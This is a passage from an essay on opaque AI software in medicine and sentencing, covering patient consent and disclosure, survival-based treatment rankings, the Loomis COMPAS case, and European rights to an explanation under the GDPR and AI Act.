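They start by assuming that AI will one day be more accurate, more reliable and better informed than any doctor. A doctor would then be obliged to align his verdicts with the software's, much as a family doctor accepts a specialist's reading of a scan. But the specialist can usually explain the reading, whereas nobody can explain the software's. The doctor therefore cannot explain to the patient how her symptoms relate to her diagnosis and treatment, and the patient cannot take part in the decision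 as an equal.

Bjerring and Busch do not claim that black-box software stops doctors from respecting patients' values. If the software recommends a treatment that conflicts with what a patient wants from life, she and her doctor can look for another. Bjerring and Busch also acknowledge evidence that cancer patients vary in how much they want to be involved in decisions.

Their argument is persuasive about the diagnosis. If the doctor must accept the software's result and cannot explain it, the woman with the spot on her lung can contribute little to deciding whether it is cancer. But she can still discuss how much surgery she would accept given an 80% risk of cancer, and whether she could bear waiting for another scan. Much of the deliberation that patient-centred medicine asks for is about such choices. It would also help her to know why the software flagged the spot as possible cancer,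 but she could give valid consent without this information.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients have always consented without complete explanations. Besides drugs like lithium, they point to idiopathic illnesses, whose cause nobody knows. In their view, a black-box diagnosis is no more an obstacle to consent than an idiopathic one. They found nothing in the papers they reviewed about whether patients can give informed consent after an idiopathic diagnosis, and they suspect that critics hold software to a double standard.

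Illness with no known cause is a less close comparison than it looks. Most people with high blood pressure have no single identifiable cause for it, but they can watch the doctor take the reading, so they have evidence that they are ill. If the woman with the spot smoked for 30 years, her doctor can probably explain why she might have cancer, but he can't show her what makes this spot look like it. The precedent of idiopathic illness shows that consent can be valid despite some gaps in understanding, but not that it can be valid despite this one. The program's record narrows the gap, because a well-tested 80% is evidence about her spot, though she has to take it on trust.

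Blackman and Veerapen make a separate argument about software that recommends treatments. If the doctor has other knowledge to weigh alongside the recommendation, he can explain his own reasons to the patient. If he has none, he could not judge an explanation from the software anyway, so he would have to rely on the software's track record.

This leaves out doctors who have no better estimate than the software's but may still recognise a bad reason, such as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. Explanations can therefore protect a patient's consent indirectly, by keeping her doctor from passing on a faulty recommendation.

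### Ranking treatments by survival

Software that ranks treatments may make a choice that belongs to the patient. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examines Watson for Oncology, an IBM program trained by cancer specialists in New York. It sorted treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those it advised against, and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer returning. McDougall takes this to mean that the ranking treated a longer life as more important than anything else, although some patients would accept a shorter life for more comfort.

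An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a patient can choose among three treatments, and a month with severe side effects is worth w of a good month to her, where w is between 0 and 1. The value of a treatment to her is

value = good months + w × months with severe side effects.

| Treatment | Total months | Months with severe side effects | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 0.25 | Value if w = 0 |
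|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 14 | 30 | 19.5 | 16 |
| B | 24 | 4 | 24 | 21 | 20 |
| C | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A program that ranks treatments by survival puts A first for everyone. But B is better for any patient whose w, the value placed on months of severe side effects, is below 0.4, and A is the worst of the three for a patient whose w is zero. The ranking would be wrong for that patient even if every survival figure were accurate.

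The doctor could ask about the patient's values after seeing the list. McDougall anticipates this reply and thinks it gives the patient too small a part, because the patient's values should determine the ranking and not just be consulted afterwards. She proposes "value-flexible" software that orders the list by each patient's priorities, and thinks it could even prompt doctors to discuss those priorities more often than they do now.

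*Should we be afraid of medical AI?* argues that McDougall confuses AI in general with machine learning, overlooks how large data sets could help tailor treatment to individuals, and does not distinguish between giving evidence-based advice and making a decision. The last distinction is important because a doctor who reads the list can still recommend B. But advice influences decisions, and a patient who hears that the computer ranked A first may not realise that the ranking rests on a preference she doesn't share.

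Durán and Jongsma argue that when software offers a single treatment, the problem is the lack of choice, not the opacity. They want the software to rank several treatments and give information about their risks. The doctor would then need to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, which is possible without explaining the algorithm.

They are right that a perfectly transparent program could rank by survival and impose the same value. But McDougall objected to a ranked list, so their remedy works only if the patient can reorder it. Opacity doesn't always prevent that. If a black box estimates survival and side effects separately, the doctor can still do the sum above with the patient's own w. The doctor can't do this if the program has learned a final ranking from other doctors' choices, because their values are built in.

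### Whether he has to mention the software

The table left open whether the doctor must tell her that software read the scan. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a similar case, in which a doctor recommends removing a patient's prostate instead of monitoring the cancer and does not mention that an AI system suggested the surgery. Cohen compares AI with subjects on which courts have ruled, such as a surgeon's inexperience, a substitute surgeon and a doctor's financial interests. On his best reading of American law, doctors are generally not liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped form a recommendation.

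He allows that the law might require more if the patient asks, the system is especially opaque, it has an outsized role in the decision, or the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care. He also notes that in some states the law of informed consent covers only surgery. Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) describes the question as still untested in the legal system and argues that patients should know how and why doctors reach their recommendations, including whether AI was involved.

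Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, reads the precedents differently. Courts already consider it relevant to a patient's autonomy when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez concludes that a machine's part in the judgement is a material fact under the D.C. Circuit's test. The proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require doctors to tell patients when AI is more than a background tool and plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. It would not require anyone to explain the AI's reasoning, and patients could not veto the AI or insist on care without it.

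Doctors can provide what the rule requires, which is a large advantage over a demand for explanations. Deciding when software takes a meaningful part is harder. In the Swedish breast screening trial, a low score meant that one radiologist read a woman's mammogram instead of two, so the software affected her care even though it diagnosed nothing. If a radiologist reads a scan first and the software then agrees, its part is much smaller. Rodriguez would leave some of the detail to professional guidance, hospital policies and product labels.

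Rodriguez opens with a patient whose doctor tells her that an MRI scan found no tumour, and who learns weeks later that an algorithm had ruled it out. Her case is difficult for consent law because the D.C. Circuit tied the duty to disclose risks to decisions about treatment, and she had no treatment to accept or refuse. She might have wanted a second opinion before going home, but a court would have to extend the rule to cover that decision.

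A patient learns little from being told only that software was involved. The woman with the spot needs to know that the program is wrong one time in five far more than she needs to know that it is a program. In her case, though, an honest doctor could hardly explain where the 80% figure came from without mentioning the software.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued in 2021 that doctors should, in some circumstances, warn patients about three dangers of AI: cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the software's assumptions and the patient's own situation. In his view, a doctor who doesn't mention these either undermines the patient's consent or fails in a more general duty to warn her of harm. Bias and mismatch fit the reasonable-patient test well if the doctor has evidence of them. For example, a patient with atrial fibrillation should hear that an ECG program is less accurate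 for people with her condition. A general warning about cyberattacks is harder to defend, because it applies equally to the hospital's other computers and doesn't help her choose between surgery and a biopsy.

*Race in the Machine* argues that people of colour should learn during the consent process that the software managing their health probably reflects centuries of unequal care. A Black patient scored by the cost model could have used this information to ask for a doctor's own assessment, but only if she knew the score existed, and no patient can correct the label a model was trained on. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, warn against confusing respect for autonomy with doing patients good or treating them fairly. Telling a patient about badly tested software respects her choice but doesn't make the software safer, so a hospital shouldn't treat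 her signature as a substitute for testing.

Even if a doctor was wrong not to mention the AI, the patient would rarely win damages. She would have to show that a prudent person who knew about the AI would have refused the treatment. If the software was more accurate than the doctor alone, most prudent people would presumably have accepted its reading. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, Cohen and Slottje (2024) look beyond liability and suggest basing a solution on shared decision-making.

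### State laws and what patients want

Some legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they use it. Another Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health care service or treatment by the day they first provide it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. In Texas, the doctor would therefore have to tell the woman with the spot about the software, but neither law requires the doctor to give her its error rate.

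California's law, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover software that reads a scan and reports only to the doctor.

Surveys suggest that patients want to be told when AI is used in their care. Jodyn Platt and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2024 that more than 60% of about 2,000 American adults considered such notification very important. Two of the same researchers reported in 2025 that about two-thirds of adults had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. These answers show a wish for notification, but they don't show that it would change anyone's decision about treatment.

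Doctors may lose a little goodwill by telling patients that they used AI. In a 2025 study at Duke University's health system, people preferred AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, but were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI had written them. Most were satisfied either way. Even a small drop in satisfaction gives clinics a reason not to disclose their use of AI where no law requires it.

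Blackman and Veerapen report, from their own experience and other research, that patients also differ in how much detail they want. They cite evidence that the public trusts accurate AI more than AI it can understand. Chan quotes a transplant survivor who wanted a lot of information and felt that doctors were hiding things when they did not provide it. A doctor could accommodate these differences by telling every patient about the software and its error rate, and offering more detail to anyone who asks.

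### If she refuses

A competent adult may refuse an operation for any reason, including distrust of the program that prompted it. But the right to decline treatment does not oblige a hospital to provide every alternative, such as a reading without the software. Bjerring and Busch mention a proposal by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. Such a right could excuse a doctor from following even a more accurate system. Rodriguez's rule does not include it, so a patient might learn that software reads every scan at her hospital and have no option except to go elsewhere.

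Where doctors can do the same job, a right to refuse may add little work if few patients use it. The Swedish radiologists made about 1.15 readings per woman with the software and 2.07 without it, so each refusal would add about 0.92 readings. If 5% of the 53,043 women in the software group had refused, radiologists would have needed about 2,440 more readings, an increase of 4%. If half had refused, the increase would have been about 40%, cancelling half of the saving in readings. When a program detects something no doctor can see, such as a weak heart on an ECG, a doctor cannot do the reading instead. A patient who refused would have to go straight to an ultrasound scan or do without the test.

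Doctors also have to tell a patient the risks of refusing. LSU Law lists *Truman v. Thomas*, a 1980 California case about a doctor's failure to warn a patient of the risks of refusing a diagnostic test. By the same logic, a woman who wants only humans to read her mammogram should hear that radiologists in the Swedish trial detected more cancers with the software, and that some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Otherwise her refusal would be as poorly informed as consent given without knowing the risks.

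When the radiologist sees the software's reading also matters, because she can't forget an alarm once she has seen it. If she records her own opinion first, as seems sensible for other reasons, the hospital can honour a patient's refusal by leaving out the software's reading. This doesn't work if the software has already decided which scans she sees first. A patient may also be happy for software to read her scan but object to a company training new software on it, and she can't express that by answering a single yes-or-no question.

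In Cohen's podcast episode *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, Cynthia Chauhan says she is "not anti AI" but cautious about it, and wants patients to help decide whether to use it. Chan suggests a way to involve them when a doctor and a black box disagree. The doctor can tell the patient about the disagreement, answer her questions, explain that nobody can see the software's reasons, and let her decide. She would need to know how often the doctor and the software have each been right in such disagreements, and a hospital that doesn't track overrides could not tell her.

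## Loomis and the risk score he could not examine

In 2013 a judge in La Crosse, Wisconsin, sent Eric Loomis to prison after reading, among other things, a program's estimate that he was likely to offend again. Neither the judge nor Loomis knew how the program had reached that estimate. Unlike a patient who distrusts the treatment her hospital's software recommends, Loomis could not refuse his sentence. His appeal became the best-known court case about acting on an output that the people involved cannot examine.

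### The score and the ruling

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley recounts the facts in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he denied it. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

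The background report for the judge included an assessment by COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, a company, designed the program to help corrections departments choose supervision and treatment. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, the risk that he will offend before trial, offend again at all, or offend violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still called them "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

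Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the court's use of the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

| Loomis's claim | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not check the score because Northpointe keeps its method secret. | He could check the answers that went into the score and argue that other facts showed it was wrong. |
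| He had a right to a sentence based on him, not on data about a group. | A score that decided the sentence would raise this problem, but a judge may weigh it with other factors. |
| He had a right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender, which COMPAS takes into account. | Using gender makes the scores more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on it. |

All seven justices upheld the sentence in July 2016, but they limited what judges may do with the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score has to carry a written warning that:

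- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the program on people in Wisconsin;
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

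Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it is hard to apply. If a judge's other reasons support the sentence, the score adds nothing, and if they don't, he has relied on it. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged a sentence imposed without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court therefore upheld a decision that the judge could defend without COMPAS. It did not hold that an official may use a score as his main reason for acting.

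The warnings are also weak protection. Véliz and colleagues describe "automation complacency", people's tendency to overestimate how reliable decision software is, and wonder whether being able to retrace a recommendation would guard against it. A judge who reads that a score may be flawed still doesn't know which way to correct it, or by how much.

### How accurate the scores were

The court had mixed evidence about how well COMPAS predicted reoffending. The general reoffending scale was 71% accurate in a New York study, which described this as satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers in California reported finding no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. In a later California study, the general scale had a value of 0.70, which met the conventional standard, but the violence scale fell short. A summary that the prosecutors cited put results from several studies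 between 0.50 and 0.73. If those figures are AUCs, as is usual in this field, 0.50 is no better than chance.

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, about 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with about 23% of White defendants. Northpointe answered that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Both could be right, because if one group's rearrest rate is higher, a score that means the same risk for everyone will usually flag a larger share of the people in that group who are not rearrested.

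ProPublica also found that 61% of the people whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years. Of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% were arrested for one in that time.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. According to University of Toronto lecture slides on the study, individuals were right 62% of the time, COMPAS about 65%, and groups that voted on their answers 67%. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, so the experiment may overstate how accurate untrained people are. Even so, these figures give little reason to think a court would lose much accuracy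 without the software.

### A secret formula and a black box

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) uses COMPAS as an example of a system that is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, not because nobody could understand it. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, including answers that recorded 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct those answers, but he could not see how much each one counted toward his score.

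Loomis's lawyers could not establish how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it used gender only to compare him with other men. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, could have settled the dispute with a brief explanation.

Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula with two features came close to matching COMPAS, which has 137. An earlier study that Abrahamson cites did as well as COMPAS with four: gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests. These results mean that courts could replace COMPAS with a formula that fits on an index card, though they don't prove that COMPAS itself is simple. Or a judge could order Northpointe to show its method to the defence's expert in confidence.

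Loomis's complaint could therefore be remedied. In a separate statement at the Michigan Supreme Court (2021), a justice wondered how a defendant could challenge a COMPAS prediction "without knowing how it was formulated". If the prediction came from a deep learning program, the defendant would still have this difficulty after full disclosure.

### The accountability objection

Critics of black boxes can turn this difficulty into a general argument:

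1. An official who uses power over a person, to her serious disadvantage, owes her reasons for the decision.
2. She must be able to contest those reasons, by showing that they are false, don't apply to her, or don't justify the decision.
3. "The system is usually right" describes how the system did with other people, so nothing she says about herself bears on it.
4. An official who can offer only the output and that record has therefore not given her reasons of the kind he owes.
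5. So nobody has answered for the decision, however accurate the system is.

This problem goes beyond the gap between justified belief and justified action. The official may have good reason to believe the output and may weigh the harms sensibly, but still wrong the person by giving her no reasoning to challenge.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, supports the second premise by appealing to informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests and values to those who decide about them, and to adapt their conduct to the rules. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to leave, and criminal courts are an extreme case. Vredenburgh argues that people in such institutions have a right to know how a rule led to a decision and what justifies the rule, and that institutions can provide these explanations without an excessive burden.

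Wisconsin's corrections department explains that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence on COMPAS even if he has never been violent. If he doesn't know that unemployment affects his score, he may not think to explain that he lost his job because his factory closed.

Lazar thinks officials owe explanations to the whole political community as well. One group's power over another is in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-government, even when the powerful use it well. It therefore has to be legitimate, and reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out that it is. Lazar's example is Northpointe's chief executive, who could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use one idea of fairness instead of another, although nobody elected the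 company to do so.

This complaint goes further than Loomis's own, because the public would have a grievance even if every score were right. Voters don't need to know why Loomis scored high, but they need to know what the program is meant to do, who chose it and how well it works. A government could publish all of that about a black box, though it could not tell voters which facts about people drive the scores.

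In medicine, the objection is strongest where patients compete for scarce resources. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) answer London in *“Just” accuracy?*, using the allocation of donor livers as their example. They agree that accuracy matters most if justice is only about results, because accurate predictions get more benefit from those resources. But justice also concerns procedure, and they argue that unexplained software undermines accountability, transparency and the avoidance of bias. They do not reject such software outright, and also advise hospitals that are considering it.

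American liver allocation shows what a contestable rule looks like. Since 2002 the waiting list has ranked most adults by a published score called MELD, originally calculated from three blood tests. One of them measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and it adds

9.57 × ln(creatinine)

points. Creatinine also depends on muscle, so smaller people, often women, can have less of it when their kidneys are just as bad. If one patient's level is 1.0 and another's is 1.3, the first gets about 2.5 points fewer. Critics could point to that term, and a version adopted in 2023 gives women 1.33 extra points. An audit of deaths on the waiting list could have exposed the disadvantage in a black box too, as the audit of the cost model did. But a woman on the list could not have worked out for herself what the score was missing.

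### Ninety-nine prisoners out of a hundred

The law seems to recognise something like the third premise. In a puzzle from the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one refused to join in. If prosecutors charge one prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99%, yet most people think a court should not convict him. A court might convict, though, on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time. A high probability of guilt therefore doesn't seem to be enough to convict.

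David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in 2012. If the accused prisoner had been the one who refused, the evidence against him would have been the same, whereas an eyewitness would probably have said something different. They also pointed out that convicting on the 99% would give prisoners no reason to stay out of the attack, because refusing would not protect them from conviction.

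COMPAS's overall accuracy of about 65% is like the evidence about the yard, because it would be the same whatever Loomis had done. His score, however, depends on his arrests and his answers, and he would presumably have scored lower with a cleaner record. A black box's output can also depend on the individual. If a patient's heart is healthy, the FDA-cleared ECG program raises no alarm about 84% of the time, so an alarm is evidence about her and not only about patients in general. Courts accept DNA matches, which also rest on statistics, because an innocent person's sample would almost certainly not match.

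The puzzle also concerns guilt for a past act, whereas sentencing depends partly on predicting what someone will do, which no one can have witnessed. A judge who thinks a man will reoffend is also comparing him with others or with his own past. So the puzzle doesn't show that officials must ignore risk scores, but it does support the narrower demand that evidence should vary with the facts of the case. A person facing a secret score or a black box cannot easily find out how much the result varies with the facts of their case.

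The Wisconsin court had another reason to bar judges from using the risk score to set the length of a sentence. Punishment is also meant to give offenders what they deserve and to deter others, and a prediction of whether one offender will reoffend is little help in judging either.

### Whether a track record is a reason

One reply denies the third premise. If a program has been right about eight in ten people like the defendant, that is some reason to believe its prediction about her. She can also contest the prediction by showing that the program did badly with people of her age, that the testers used the wrong label, or that her file contains someone else's arrests.

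I think this reply is right about reasons, so the objection is weaker than its supporters suppose. But the reply also shows how poor the case for COMPAS was. A reason based on a track record is only as good as that record, and in Broward County 39 of every 100 people rated likely to reoffend were not arrested again within two years. Loomis in effect contested the record through an expert, who testified that the court didn't know which population COMPAS had compared him with. The state could not cite a Wisconsin validation study in response because none existed.

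The reply also doesn't explain how she could show that the program is wrong about her. Suppose it is right about 80% of people like her, and she is sure she is among the other 20%. Unless she can learn what the program responded to, she can't tell whether it has already counted the facts that she thinks set her apart. A defendant might tell the judge that he has stopped drinking, and neither of them would know whether the score already reflected that.

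### Answering for the choice of system

Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that medical AI needs institutional explanations more than explanations of each output. On this view, a hospital should be able to say why it adopted a system, how it tested the system, how the system fits into care and who is responsible for it. This makes the institution responsible for the rule and the official responsible for following it.

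People already accept some decisions that are not justified case by case. A 15-year-old who drives well still cannot get a licence, and no official has to show that she in particular would be dangerous, though the legislature has to defend the age limit itself. The limit is public, it applies for only a few years, and anyone can see what it depends on. A black box has none of these advantages, so an institution that uses one has to compensate with better evidence and a real route of appeal.

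Wisconsin did not meet this standard. Its corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a validation study there. The sentencing judge used the program for a purpose its makers had not intended. A hospital whose system had been tested in a trial like the Swedish one would be in a much stronger position. But prisoners and patients seldom have much say in which system is chosen, so it matters whether someone independent will hear their complaints and can withdraw the system.

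### Judges who cannot explain themselves either

John Zerilli and three colleagues asked in 2019 whether we judge software by a stricter standard than we judge people. Nobody can trace a judge's decision through her brain. We ask her instead to explain what she believed and wanted to achieve, and psychologists have long doubted that such explanations are always true. Zerilli and his colleagues think it would be unfair to demand more than this of software.

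The Wisconsin justices had a similar worry about unaided judgement, and quoted their own earlier warning against conclusions about human nature that merely seem "intuitively correct at the moment". Prince and colleagues likewise describe decisions about futile treatment as often subjective, unstandardised and opaque. Some hospitals let a special committee decide whether care is futile. Critics reply that this only moves the decision to another set of doctors, usually without outside review.

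In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. One reason to agree with them is that software can fail in ways people do not. We can ask a driver who hits a pedestrian what he saw, but if a driverless car hits one, an explanation in terms of its "reasons" may be useless, and engineers may have to look at how the car works.

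Two other differences matter more for Loomis. A judge who gives a reason commits herself to it. If she says that four offences on probation rule out probation, the next defendant with one offence can quote her, and an appeal court can find the reason bad in law, whatever her private motives. A score gives them no such reason to quote or review. Bias in a program also reaches more people than bias in one judge, because the program repeats the same error in every court that uses it.

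So I think a double standard is defensible where software replaces reasons that officials would otherwise have to state. Where people already give no reviewable reasons, as on some futility committees, the comparison with people supports critics of black boxes much less, and it is better to demand that both people and software improve.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg go further. They distinguish several meanings of a "right to an explanation" and argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right. Those kinds include explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Even if they are correct, the official might still have a weaker duty to give the person a fair chance to challenge the decision, and an explanation would be one way to do that.

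### Compensation without blame

A defender of black boxes can also argue that an institution can answer for a decision without being to blame for it. When a reliable program harms someone, perhaps nobody was careless, but the institution can still compensate the person harmed. The United States compensates some people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, and New Zealand does the same for many injuries from medical treatment.

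This is a good answer to "who will put it right?" but not to "why did you do this to me?". It also requires someone to find the errors. If COMPAS overrated Loomis's risk and a judge relied on it, nobody would know, because a man in prison has no chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble. A court therefore could not compensate him. Doctors can often detect a program's errors, since a pathologist can examine the tissue that a surgeon removed because of its alarm.

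### Where the objection holds for medicine

The first premise is about power, but most doctors advise patients rather than rule over them. How far the objection applies depends on whether the patient can refuse and whether anyone will find out if the output is wrong.

| Use of the software | Can the patient refuse the result? | Would an error come to light? | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
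| ECG alarm that leads to an ultrasound scan | Yes | Within days | Hardly |
| 80% cancer estimate that leads a doctor to recommend surgery | Yes | Usually, but perhaps only after the operation | Weakly, if she knows the error rate and the alternatives |
| Low score that gives a mammogram one reader | Rarely in practice | Within about two years | Partly, though a trial can justify the rule |
| Ranking for a donor liver | No | Seldom | Yes |
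| Verdict that treatment is futile | Often no | Almost never | Yes, most strongly |

A patient whom a program ranks too low to receive the last available liver is in a position much closer to Loomis's than the patient whose doctor recommends surgery for the lung spot, because the program's decision goes against her. Another person gains from it, she cannot decline it, and she may die before anyone learns whether the ranking was right.

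Emergencies are an exception. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert for an unconscious patient should not delay antibiotics until she can explain the score, and she can account for the decision afterwards. An insurer that refuses to pay for treatment because of a program's forecast cannot cite an emergency, and it also has a financial interest in what the program predicts.

The objection is strongest against programs that output a decision instead of a probability. A family can argue that a 3% chance of waking is worth trying for, but if the output is only "futile", the family loses even the argument it could have had with a committee.

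### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

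A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

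This would have dealt with Northpointe's secrecy. It also suggests a test that works on a black box, since a person can change one entry and run the program again without understanding it, as the pneumonia researchers could have done with asthma. Loomis could have learned, for example, that three fewer arrests would have lowered his risk score from eight to six, which would have given him something to contest.

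The GDPR would not have directly helped a European defendant in Loomis's position, because it does not cover the work of criminal justice authorities. Its rule on automated decisions is also limited to those made solely by automated means, though the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The *EU AI Act* of 2024 goes further on this point. Its Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the system is a high-risk one listed in the Act's Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right also covers decisions in which a human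 takes part. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to explain how the system reached its output, so an authority could use a black box and still comply, provided it could explain the rest of its decision.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that summer postponed much of the Act but kept the general date of application, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). For Annex III systems, it postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027, which does not affect Article 86 in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date unchanged.

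The right is weaker than the date suggests, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Someone could argue that no system meets the description in Article 86 until December 2027, although the article's reference to a list suggests otherwise. The postponed sections also include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them, so for now a person may not know that she has a reason to ask for an explanation. Systems already on the market get a further grace period unless their makers significantly change the design. For systems meant for public authorities, that period ends in August 2030.

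Annex III covers software that assesses the risk of someone reoffending, so a European version of COMPAS would fall under Article 86. The annex also covers emergency triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for essential healthcare. Most diagnostic programs that count as high-risk do so because they are medical devices, which the Act covers in a different annex. A patient whom a program turned away from publicly funded care could therefore demand an explanation under Article 86, but the woman whose scan a program read probably could not.
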